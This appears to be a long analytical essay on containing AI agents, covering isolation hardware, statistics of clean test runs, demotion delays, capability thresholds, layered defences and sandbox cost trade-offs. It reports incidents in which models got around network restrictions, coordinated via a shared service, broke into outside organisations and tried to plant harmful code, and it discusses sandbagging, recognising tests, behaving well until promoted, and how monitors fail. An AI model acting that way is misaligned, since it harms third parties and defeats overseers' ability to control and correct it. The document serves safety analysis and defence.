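One objection to Guillotine is that it would slow models down, because they exchange huge amounts of data with graphics processors and every request to those processors goes through a hypervisor core. Mickens and colleagues accept that their design would make models more expensive to run, but they don't estimate by how much. They could reduce the expense by checking large batches of work at once, though each check would then reveal less about what the model was doing.

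Edera also points out that a detector has to suit a particular model, as Mickens and colleagues say too. Every new type of model might need a new detector, and hardware that lasts for years can't make up for a detector that nobody has adapted. This problem seems more serious than the loss of speed, because the rules for moving between levels depend on the detector's alarms.

Edera adds that isolation doesn't prevent a system from doing harm through permitted channels, such as by sending a convincing email. Guillotine could log the email, but at its standard level it would block the email only if the detector flagged it.

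Edera considers cutting cables and burning data centres closer to science fiction than to engineering. But physical disconnection is ordinary, and cutting a cable only makes it harder for someone to reconnect the model too early. Destroying a data centre is harder to justify, because it achieves nothing if a copy of the model is already running elsewhere, and if there is no copy, taking the data centre offline would usually be enough.

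The design also requires new processors and covers only finished models in use, whereas the OpenAI model that got around its internet restrictions in September 2026 was still in training. *Airlock* (2026) pursues a similar separation through confidential computing, a processor feature that protects a virtual machine's memory from the computer's own operating system and hypervisor. The supervisor runs in a virtual machine protected this way, so it should keep enforcing its rules and keep its logs intact even if the agent takes over both its sandbox and the operating system underneath. A flaw in the processor could still break this protection.

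### What a clean record can support

Most people would promote a system to a higher level of access because it had behaved well at the lower one. Suppose it crosses its boundary in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no crossing in n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of seeing no crossing in n tests is 5% when the crossing rate p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A higher rate would make that result even less likely, so testers who see no crossing can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

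| Clean runs | Upper limit on the rate | Crossings still possible in a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If a system completes 3,000 test runs without crossing the boundary, that supports the claim that it crosses in fewer than 0.1% of runs, which still allows up to 1,000 crossings in a million runs. That might be acceptable if a crossing means reading the wrong folder, but not if it means attacking another company. To bring the limit down to one in a million, testers would need three million clean runs, which would take 125 days on 1,000 machines if each run took an hour.

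The 95% describes the test, not the system. A system with a rate of 0.1% or more would pass a 3,000-run test at most 5% of the time. Developers lose this protection if they keep retesting. If they retrain a system with a rate of 0.1% after each failed test, but the retraining doesn't change the rate, the system has about a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 tests.

A single crossing needn't permanently disqualify a system. It raises the upper limit on the crossing rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so testers would need roughly 4,700 runs in total to support "below 0.1%". They should set this rule in advance because they may be tempted to explain a crossing away afterwards.

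Runs are also rarely independent. Testers might run 30 scenarios 100 times each, for 3,000 runs. If the system always behaves the same way in a given scenario, they have only 30 independent observations, and the upper limit is 10% instead of 0.1%. Testers therefore learn much more from new scenarios than from repetitions.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a clean result of this sort. OpenAI gave its models the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the July incident and left tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The post doesn't give the number of tests. Even 100 would be enough to show that Astra did this far less often than Sol, but the upper limit on Astra's own rate would be about 3% after 100 independent tests, or 0.3% after 1,000.

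### When good behaviour does not carry over

All these calculations assume that the system will behave after promotion as it did before. A system without internet access can't misuse a website, so its clean record is no evidence of how it would behave online. Operators have to start a new count at every level, and they can't collect the most relevant evidence until they have granted the access.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for very long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. It tested the monitor by replaying some of the earlier tasks on which the model had misbehaved, then restored limited access. This is a sensible way to withdraw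 and restore access, but it worked because the first group of users was small and the failures were visible.

The evidence is also weaker if the system can recognise tests. If it recognises 80% of them and always behaves well in those, only 600 of 3,000 clean runs show how it acts when it believes the situation is real. The upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour in real situations is then 0.5%, five times as high as if all 3,000 runs counted. If it recognises every test, the runs set no upper limit.

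A system might also behave well on purpose until it reaches the level it wants. The promotion rule would give it a reason to, because crossing a boundary at a low level would gain it little and forfeit the promotion. Operators cannot distinguish such a system from a trustworthy one by its clean runs, however many there are. They can reduce what it gains by waiting if they withhold the most dangerous actions at every level, regardless of its record. They can also widen access for only a few closely watched tasks at first, which limits what the system can achieve the first time it crosses a boundary.

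*Containment Verification* (2026) distinguishes this kind of evidence from a proof. Testing supports claims only about the inputs tried. A proof about the software that carries out the system's requests can cover every possible request, whatever the system's goals. With such a proof, operators could be sure, for example, that a system on probation could not send email. They would still have to judge whether the actions they allow are safe, which is usually the harder part of a promotion.

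### What a slow demotion costs

A restriction can't undo what happened before it took effect. If a system takes harmful actions at a steady rate r, each does damage h on average, and T is the time that people and machines need to notice the problem, decide and act, the total harm is about

H = r × h × T

Promotion usually increases h because the system can reach more valuable things. If h doubles, operators have to halve either the delay or the rate to keep expected harm the same.

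In OpenAI's September incident, more than nine-tenths of the delay came after the problem was detected. A model in training got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run didn't stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

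OpenAI then built a service called Control Room. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job must get permission from this service before a model generates output, and that every job involving agents needs an approved safety case, a documented argument that the job is safe. Once Control Room receives an order to stop a job, the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it refuses every request, much as Guillotine goes offline when its signals stop.

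Suppose an agent runs 20 commands a minute and 1% of them are harmful, so it runs one harmful command every five minutes. The table compares September's delays with the same alarm followed by an immediate decision, and with OpenAI's targets of 30 minutes to raise an alert and another 30 to review it.

| Case | Notice and begin review | Decide and stop | Harmful commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| September incident | 18 minutes | About 150 minutes | About 34 |
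| Same alarm, immediate decision, Control Room | 18 minutes | 35 seconds | About 4 |
| OpenAI's targets, at their limits | 30 minutes | 30 minutes 35 seconds | About 12 |

OpenAI wants to cut the 35 seconds to zero, but in the second case this would remove only about 3% of the remaining delay. Faster detection and clear authority to stop a run would help much more. Running more agents also multiplies the harm. In the second case, 100 agents at the same rate would produce about 400 harmful commands.

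Harm can grow faster than the steady rate assumed here. If a break-in spreads so that the number of compromised computers doubles every 30 minutes, one compromised computer becomes about 48 during September's delay, but only one or two in 19 minutes. Demotion can't prevent harm that is complete almost at once, such as the leak of a password, so operators have to keep the password out of reach at every level. Control Room stops only the model's output, so a program that the model has already started on another computer may keep running.

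Operators have good reason to restrict access first and investigate afterwards, because delay gives a system more time to do harm. After the September incident, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. A demotion this broad is disruptive, and a company that had to order one after every false alarm would soon become reluctant to do so. A less disruptive first step, such as pausing one job, makes it easier to act on weak evidence.

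### Levels based on what a system can do

Safety levels can also depend on how dangerous something could be, regardless of how well it has behaved. For example, laboratories use four biosafety levels, with stricter precautions for more dangerous microbes. Unlike a microbe, an AI system might make plans and behave better during an inspection.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) proposed a four-level scale of escape potential for AI, from ordinary software at level 0 to systems at level 3 that could and would break through most security measures. Level 1 covered programs that stumble on unexpected shortcuts, and level 2 covered learning systems that deliberately try to hack their environment. The paper recommended close monitoring at both levels but saw little risk of a hostile escape, partly because such systems had learned in simulators and would struggle in the real world. That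 reasoning no longer holds for agents that train on real software.

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, introduced in 2023, were loosely modelled on biosafety levels. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) summarises the original scheme. ASL-1 systems posed no meaningful catastrophic risk, ASL-2 systems showed early signs of dangerous abilities, and ASL-3 systems substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or had limited autonomy. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4 and above in as much detail. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) objected that this open-ended scale made risks harder to assess. An open end seems unavoidable when nobody knows how capable systems will become, but developers may then reach a level before anyone has decided what it requires. Even the ASL-3 containment measures, which Anthropic had already applied, read more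 like goals and examples than precise definitions, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What this triggers |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or find and exploit useful software flaws | Strong security during development, and safeguards before outside release or large-scale internal use |
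| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified safeguards, which must then apply during development too |

A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends a decision. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The company's leadership also appoints the group's members and can decide without them. This process relies much more on one person's judgement than Guillotine does, where even four administrators who favour wider access cannot grant it.

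The main danger with thresholds is that a model may deliberately do badly on a test, stay below the threshold, and escape the stricter safeguards. OpenAI treats measured ability as a minimum, and if it suspects deliberate underperformance, it may use a cautious estimate of the model's true ability. The framework also suggests testing whether a model can get past weaker versions of the company's security controls. If the model tries and fails, the real controls have some margin.

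In April 2025, OpenAI expected to revise the framework before any model became Critical. It announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, but the 2025 definition of that threshold still applied in late October. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that a second Critical model, GPT-6.1 Terra, was by then available to all ChatGPT Plus subscribers. OpenAI gives entering invoices into accounting software as an example of a job for Terra. A model at the highest threshold can thus have wide access if its developer judges the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI delayed some of Astra's training while it strengthened the safeguards, but it also wrote the standard, ran the tests and decided that the result was good enough.

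The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the competitor, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Even with these conditions, one company's weak safeguards could lead another to weaken its own.

Common thresholds would reduce this pressure. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a proposal to require every developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI suggests measuring ability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that these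 scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published scores because they come from its internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

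## How reliable several imperfect layers are together

Operators rarely rely on a single boundary. They might run an agent in a virtual machine, restrict its network access and have a monitor check its actions, so that it can cause harm outside the sandbox only if all three fail. Security engineers call this defence in depth. It works very well only when the layers fail for unrelated reasons.

### The arithmetic of layers

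If three layers each miss 10% of harmful attempts and their failures are independent, all three miss a given attempt with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures have a cause that disables all three layers at once. Each layer still misses 10%, but 1% comes from the common cause and 9% from causes of its own. The chance that all three fail is about

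0.01 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.0107

or 1.1%, roughly ten times as high. With n layers, a miss rate of q for each, and a shared fraction β, the general formula is

βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

| Layers | Independent failures | 1% of failures shared | 10% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.08% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.20% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1.01% |

A fourth layer cuts the overall failure rate tenfold if the layers fail independently, but hardly changes it if they share a tenth of their failures. In the second case, operators would gain much more by removing the causes of shared failures than by adding another layer.

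Testing each layer on its own doesn't reveal a common cause of failure, because each layer misses 10% of attempts whether or not there is one. Testers have to test each layer on the attempts that have already got past the others. An independent third layer would miss 10% of those. With the common cause, it would miss nearly 60%, because most attempts that get past two layers are the kind that get past every layer.

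In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused 13.6% of all the commands, so if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have refused about 16 of those 116, but they refused only six. Perhaps the missed commands resembled legitimate ones closely enough to get past both the check and the testers.

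Layers can fail together even when they share no components, because some attempts are harder to stop than others. If each of three layers misses 1% of ordinary attempts but 91% of the most skilful tenth, each misses 10% on average. Multiplying those averages suggests that 0.1% of attempts get past all three layers, but the actual figure is about 7.5%. Multiplying miss rates measured on clumsy attacks is therefore a bad way to estimate how often a highly skilled system would get through.

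Multiplying the layers' failure rates assumes that the system has to get past every layer in one attempt. Against three independent layers that each fail 10% of the time, this would take 1,000 attempts on average. If the system can keep its progress after each success, it needs about ten attempts per layer, or 30 in all. The multiplication therefore holds only if somebody notices and repairs a broken layer before the system gets past the next one. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* argues that a group of agents facing several independent controls must get around all of them simultaneously. In July the agents didn't have to, because they posted their discoveries on a shared message board and others continued from there.

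### Isolation that the agents defeated

Several kinds of common cause contributed to incidents in 2026. One was a service that many sandboxes shared. In July, OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the service that supplied their software packages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI had tested this sandbox beforehand. But the package service had internet access so it could download software, and many sandboxes used it with the same login. The service connected the sandboxes to one another as well as to the internet, so a weakness in it affected all of them.

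Several other layers were missing because of how OpenAI ran the evaluation. It left out its product filters to measure the models' full capabilities. It also didn't use its products' system prompts, the model that reviews risky actions, or the monitors that read written reasoning. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI ran the action reviewer on some of the recorded runs and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI therefore had many more safeguards than were protecting this evaluation.

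People noticed some of the activity early. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to an evaluation in which agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

The agents' heavy use crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline the next day, revoked the agents' credentials and repaired the flaws it had found. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or how much the communication mattered. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a day later. OpenAI began to stop the evaluation on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the first observation and three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in.

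Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises gaps in monitoring and governance. OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. These accounts are compatible, but the response seems to have been the easiest thing to get right. If staff had stopped the evaluation on 27 June and kept it stopped until they understood the activity, they would have acted two weeks before the break-in. A response team is also a shared point of failure, because more monitors add little if the same few people judge every alarm and underestimate it.

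OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI investigated the incident with monitors it had improved using hindsight, and such monitors may perform worse on an unfamiliar kind of attack. An earlier alarm also didn't lead anyone to stop the run.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Their independent analysis helps explain how the agents worked together, but OpenAI's own account is still the main source on the observation in May and the decision in June.

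The layers failed in a similar order in OpenAI's September training run, when a model got around its internet restrictions. Detection had gone from taking weeks to taking minutes, and stopping the run had become the weakest layer.

### Isolation that was never closed

Claude models broke into three organisations after a configuration error left their test environment with internet access, which neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew about.

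Anthropic found these three incidents by searching 141,006 evaluation runs, six of which were involved. The search missed a fourth, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target. Anthropic discovered it in August while collecting records for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude read the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and reported finding no other case as serious. The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it works. But the reviewer and the models it reviewed were all versions of Claude, so they may overlook the same things.

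All four incidents happened in environments built by the same partner, and a single false assumption, that the network was closed, weakened several layers. Claude's prompt described the network as closed, and nobody was watching the tests live for damage to real systems. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can also adopt the model's mistakes, so the same assumption could have weakened that layer too. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old records, one of this kind missed the most serious case because it accepted Claude's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably.

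Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and were reckless in pursuing the task. It also reconsidered an encouraging case from July, in which one model stopped its attack after realising that the target was real. When Anthropic reran that model from earlier points in the same session, it usually continued the attack, so its restraint was not a reliable layer of containment.

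Anthropic took longer than OpenAI to detect its incidents. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar objected that the earliest incident then known had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The January case, which came to light later, went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and the two affected organisations it could reach at first had noticed nothing either. The criticism seems fair, although Anthropic did search its records without any complaint from the victims.

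Isolation that was misconfigured needs a different fix from isolation that was broken through. A stronger hypervisor would not have helped Anthropic, because nothing had to break through one. Trying to contact an outside address from inside the sandbox before each run would have taken almost no effort and would have revealed the open connection. OpenAI's sandbox might well have passed the same check, because its direct connection was closed and the agents had to find an indirect one.

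### The AI Security Institute's test

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 agents had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests, in which the network was open on purpose. The agents had been asked to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, but some instead acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project.

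AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

That is 8% of all runs and 21% of those with Mythos 5, but neither figure estimates how often the models would do this in normal use. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The agents had open internet access and a task that called for an attack, and nobody had told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs without that error.

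The 19 actions also weren't independent. Most came from one sustained effort by a single agent, which left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used. Counting each action as separate evidence would exaggerate how much the test shows. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely this behaviour is elsewhere. But the test does show that agents can behave this way without being asked, which is a good reason to plan for it.

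The agents never tried to break out of AISI's sandbox or attack its other systems, so the isolation worked as designed. But the agents had open internet access, so the isolation protected only AISI. The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, until general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff then ended every run within an hour. Outside AISI, the last layer of protection was people who had never agreed to take part in the test, including a project maintainer who spotted the harmful code and refused it.

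AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI had all removed safeguards from these tests to measure the models' full ability. This is sensible, but it makes the remaining layers more important. Anthropic now says that testing without the usual safeguards is safe only if the test is properly contained. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as the models improved.

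### What the organisations changed

OpenAI's new network design addresses failures that could defeat several layers at once. It requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, with one set of network limits at the sandbox and another, independent set around the whole cluster of computers. An attacker who finds a flaw in one set should still have to get past the other, but the two could share a mistake, for example if an engineer approved the same unsafe destination in both. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach, and preventing a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

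OpenAI warns that such mistakes can arise from several unrelated changes over days or weeks, so one inspection isn't enough. It is therefore developing tools that use its own models to regularly attack the research environment. Similarity between models is a weakness in a monitor, but it is useful in this testing because a tester that resembles the contained system will probably try what that system would try.

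OpenAI has extended its monitoring to more training and evaluation. AISI is adding monitors that watch each test live and can block actions. Its staff used to grant internet access by default and must now justify it each time. Anthropic set rules for outside testers before it resumed its own testing, and moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

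Nolan (2026) reports that while the companies made repairs, Anthropic also paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks and OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. A pause limits new harm and frees staff for repairs, but operators can only pause the systems they know about. OpenAI's teams reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work with the family of models behind most of the July attack, but six days later the company found another version and shut it down.

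### Safety cases for containment

Since the September incident, OpenAI has required safety cases for agents' research jobs. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the practice to both developing and deploying AI systems, which matters for containment because the model in the September incident was still in training.

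In 2024, AISI published a template for one easy kind of safety case, which argues that a system isn't capable of serious cyberattacks. Developers can't use that argument for models that have just carried some out. They have to argue from the layers around the model instead. A safety case for containing an agent might claim that:

- the agent has no route to the internet, even through a service that has one;
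- if it finds a route, a monitor will raise an alarm within a stated time;
- a named person or program will then stop the run within a stated time;
- no single flaw, error or decision can defeat all these protections.

Writing this down before July would have drawn attention to the package service and raised the question of what would happen if it failed, though it couldn't have revealed flaws that nobody knew about. The reasoning monitors weren't running on that evaluation, so OpenAI couldn't have cited them to support the second claim.

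The last claim is the hardest to support, because testing each layer separately provides no evidence about it. Operators could test it by staging harmless escapes and having the monitors, shutdown tools and staff all respond as they would to a real one. If the three layers in the earlier example share a tenth of their failures, they would have only about a 4% chance of catching all of 300 staged escapes. Catching all 300 would therefore be fairly good evidence against a common cause that large. However, these drills take a lot of staff time and cover only escapes that the testers thought of.

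A safety case also goes out of date. AISI's decision about internet access was once reasonable, and a written argument for it might have been too. Each case should list the changes that would invalidate it, such as a more capable model or a new service inside the sandbox. It also needs a reviewer who can reject it. If the team that wants to start a run also approves the argument for starting it, the safety case and the decision have a common cause of failure.

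### Early evidence on the changes

The September incident is the closest thing to a field test of OpenAI's changes, and the results were mixed. The monitor worked, but the run's network limits and the automatic stop failed. This happened only weeks after the company had described its new protections, though it was still introducing some of them.

Tests of the models themselves have also given mixed results. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-6 Astra never tried to reach the tempting targets, though GPT-5.6 Sol often had. But on 28 September, AISI reported that in simulations Astra attempted unsanctioned software supply-chain attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. The two tests measured different things, so both results may be right. Together they suggest that a model that behaves better in the situation that caused the last incident may not behave better in others.

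Anthropic recreated the situation behind its most serious incident and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A 30% rate is still far too high to rely on the model's own restraint as a layer. The newer models also took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result is hard to apply to real systems, as with Anthropic's Siren tests in November.

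These tests measure how models behave and provide little evidence of how often the new layers fail together. AISI's 1 October update on its own test environment describes the security changes it had made and the work that remained. A few months without a reported incident would be only weak evidence that the layers now work, since Anthropic's January incident went undiscovered, and therefore unreported, for months.

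## What stronger containment costs

Operators can make almost any sandbox safer by closing another channel, but the AI system can then usually do less useful work. Operators therefore have to decide how much risk to accept to keep the system useful.

### How far to open the boundary

Let V(a) be the value of running a system with access a, p(a) the probability of a serious incident, and H the size of the harm. Operators who want the largest expected benefit choose a to maximise

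V(a) − p(a) × H

They should keep opening the boundary as long as a little more access adds more value than expected harm, and stop where the two are equal:

V′(a) = p′(a) × H

The left side is the value of a little more access, and the right side is the resulting increase in the probability of harm, multiplied by the size of that harm.

In practice, operators choose between a few settings. Suppose a software company runs a coding agent, and a serious incident would cost it $10 million. All figures in this table are illustrative and per month.

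| Setting | Value | Chance of an incident | Expected harm | Value minus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | $40,000 | 0.01% | $1,000 | $39,000 |
| Approved sites only | $70,000 | 0.1% | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| Monitored internet | $90,000 | 0.4% | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| Open internet | $100,000 | 2% | $200,000 | −$100,000 |

The company should allow access to approved sites but not monitored internet. Moving from offline to approved sites adds $30,000 of value and $9,000 of expected harm, while moving from approved sites to monitored internet adds $20,000 of value and $30,000 of expected harm. The total value of monitored internet would still exceed its total expected harm, so a company that checks only whether its agent is worth running can easily give the agent too much access.

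The best setting also depends on how much an incident would cost. With the other figures unchanged, the choice would be:

| Cost of an incident | Best setting |
|---|---|
| Below $625,000 | Open internet |
| $625,000 to $6.7 million | Monitored internet |
| $6.7 million to $33 million | Approved sites only |
| $33 million to $400 million | Offline |
| Above $400 million | Don't run the agent |

### How the best setting moves

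Suppose the company switches to a more capable model that doubles the agent's value in every setting but can do ten times as much damage, so that an incident costs $100 million. If the probability of an incident in each setting stays the same, offline is the best setting, worth $70,000 a month after expected harm, compared with $40,000 for approved sites. But if better training also cuts each probability to a tenth, monitored internet is the best setting, worth $140,000. So a more capable system may warrant more access or less, depending on how likely it is to cause an incident.

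Developers have made both adjustments. When OpenAI (2025) introduced its cloud version of Codex in May 2025, the agent had no internet access while it worked. By September, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) listed configurable network access among the product's safeguards. Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to release Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the blast radius too large. Anthropic expects that it will be appropriate to release similarly capable models more widely as safeguards improve and defenders secure critical systems. Securing those systems would reduce the harm from an incident even if the model stayed the same.

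Greater capability can also weaken the boundary. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a post from the security company Trail of Bits, which found that GPT-5.6-Cyber succeeded against ordinary virtual machines so often that it "removed all doubt". The company concludes that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills, because too much of the machine's software is open to attack. Even giving the machine a display adds to this exposure.

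If the same thing happened to the company in the example, the chance of an incident with approved sites only might rise from 0.1% to 0.35%, close to the 0.4% for monitored internet. The stricter setting would then give up $20,000 of value to avoid only $5,000 of expected harm, so on these figures, monitored internet would be the better choice. The company would still do better to improve its isolation first, because the $5,000 assumes that an incident does $10 million of damage, and the agent's new skills seem likely to let it do far more.

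### Where the calculation breaks down

The calculation needs a fairly good estimate of the probabilities, and operators rarely have one. In the original example, monitored internet would be worth allowing if it added less than 0.2 percentage points to the monthly chance of an incident. The table uses 0.3 points. If the true figure could be anywhere from 0.03 to 3, the company can't tell which setting is better. Experience doesn't help much, since two years without an incident only support the claim that the monthly chance is below about 12%.

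Catastrophic harm causes a worse problem. If the worst incident would cost $10 trillion, then running even the offline agent, worth $40,000 a month, would be justified only if the monthly chance of that incident were below one in 250 million. Nobody can measure a probability that small. Averaging the benefits and harms also makes little sense, because no number of good months would make up for the bad one, and most of the people harmed would have had no share in the benefits.

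Experts disagree widely about the risk of catastrophe. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the risk that AI systems take over at perhaps as high as 50% without significant additional precautions. Christiano led AI safety at the US government's main AI agency and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* objects that such figures seem precise but depend on assumptions, and that people should carefully examine those assumptions and the steps that would lead to a catastrophe. Although its writers say they have no special expertise in AI, this advice is sound. It doesn't show that the risk is small, however. Christiano's figure is about AI development as a whole, so nobody could use it to choose a setting for one coding agent.

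Operators can still act without agreeing on a probability. They can list the actions that could lead to a catastrophe, such as operating a power station's controls, and prohibit them outright. They can use the calculation for the remaining choices, where the worst outcome is a loss they could survive and pay for.

### OpenAI's Codex sandbox

OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* (November 2026) describes how the company made these choices for commands that Codex runs on a user's computer. OpenAI wanted conservative defaults that still allow meaningful work. The table gives the default for a typical programming project and what each restriction does or would do.

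| Restriction | What it prevents | What it makes harder | On by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write only inside the project folder | Damage to files elsewhere | Installing software for the whole computer | Yes |
| Don't change Codex's settings or the project's version history | Planting commands that run later without the sandbox | Presumably, saving a finished change to the history | Yes |
| No network | Uploading stolen data | Downloading packages | Yes |
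| Read only inside the project folder | Reading passwords and keys stored elsewhere | Running compilers and build tools, which need files from elsewhere | No |

OpenAI leaves file reading open because closing it would break many ordinary tasks, and accepts that commands may be able to read sensitive files, such as settings files that contain access keys. As in Claude Code, this is tolerable mainly because the network is closed. A user who turns on the network to download a package increases the risk from every readable file. The simple calculation can understate this risk if operators estimate each opening separately, because two openings together may be much riskier than the sum of their separate risks.

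NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* sets similar priorities. It calls three controls mandatory: blocking network access to arbitrary sites, blocking writes outside the project folder, and protecting settings files wherever they are. It also recommends blocking reads outside that folder, but as an additional measure that operators should adapt to their work and tolerance for risk.

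OpenAI also describes a danger that remains even when all the default restrictions work. An agent could tamper with a tool in the project folder, in a place that version-control software often ignores, so the change might not appear in the user's list of edits. If the user's editor later ran that tool automatically, the altered code would run outside the sandbox. To prevent this, OpenAI relies partly on a soft boundary, the model's training and alignment.

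A virtual machine or container could confine the work more tightly, but OpenAI chose the operating system's own restrictions. Many programmers have customised their laptops over the years, and reproducing that setup in a container takes work. Some tools also have to run directly on the laptop.

Users can change the defaults to suit a task. Someone who wants Codex to organise photographs can let it change the pictures folder but keep network access blocked. For a code review, they can allow access to online documentation but make the source files read-only. Setting access for each task keeps Codex more useful than applying one strict setting to everything, but it takes effort and an understanding of what each permission does.

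### Effects on users and visibility

Strict boundaries can make a system more convenient. Claude Code's sandbox limits the damage that commands can do, so Anthropic could let many of them run without asking the user, which cut permission prompts by 84%. Anthropic also provides a ready-made container in which Claude Code can run unattended, with no approval prompts.

Fewer prompts might also help people pay attention to the ones that remain, though the 84% figure doesn't measure whether users became better at refusing dangerous requests. NVIDIA warns of approval fatigue, but it also recommends asking for new approval every time an agent wants to do something its isolation would normally forbid, because one approval shouldn't cover many later actions. Operators can follow both pieces of advice only if agents rarely need exceptions, so they have to plan the permitted channels well in advance.

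Better tools can also reduce the effort of setting up a strong sandbox. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototypes that run every command from Claude Code, Codex or another agent inside a separate Linux environment. The environment can access only the folders and network addresses the user allows, and the simplest demonstration takes two commands to start. These are still prototypes, but they suggest that some of the effort of isolating an agent comes from awkward software and could disappear.

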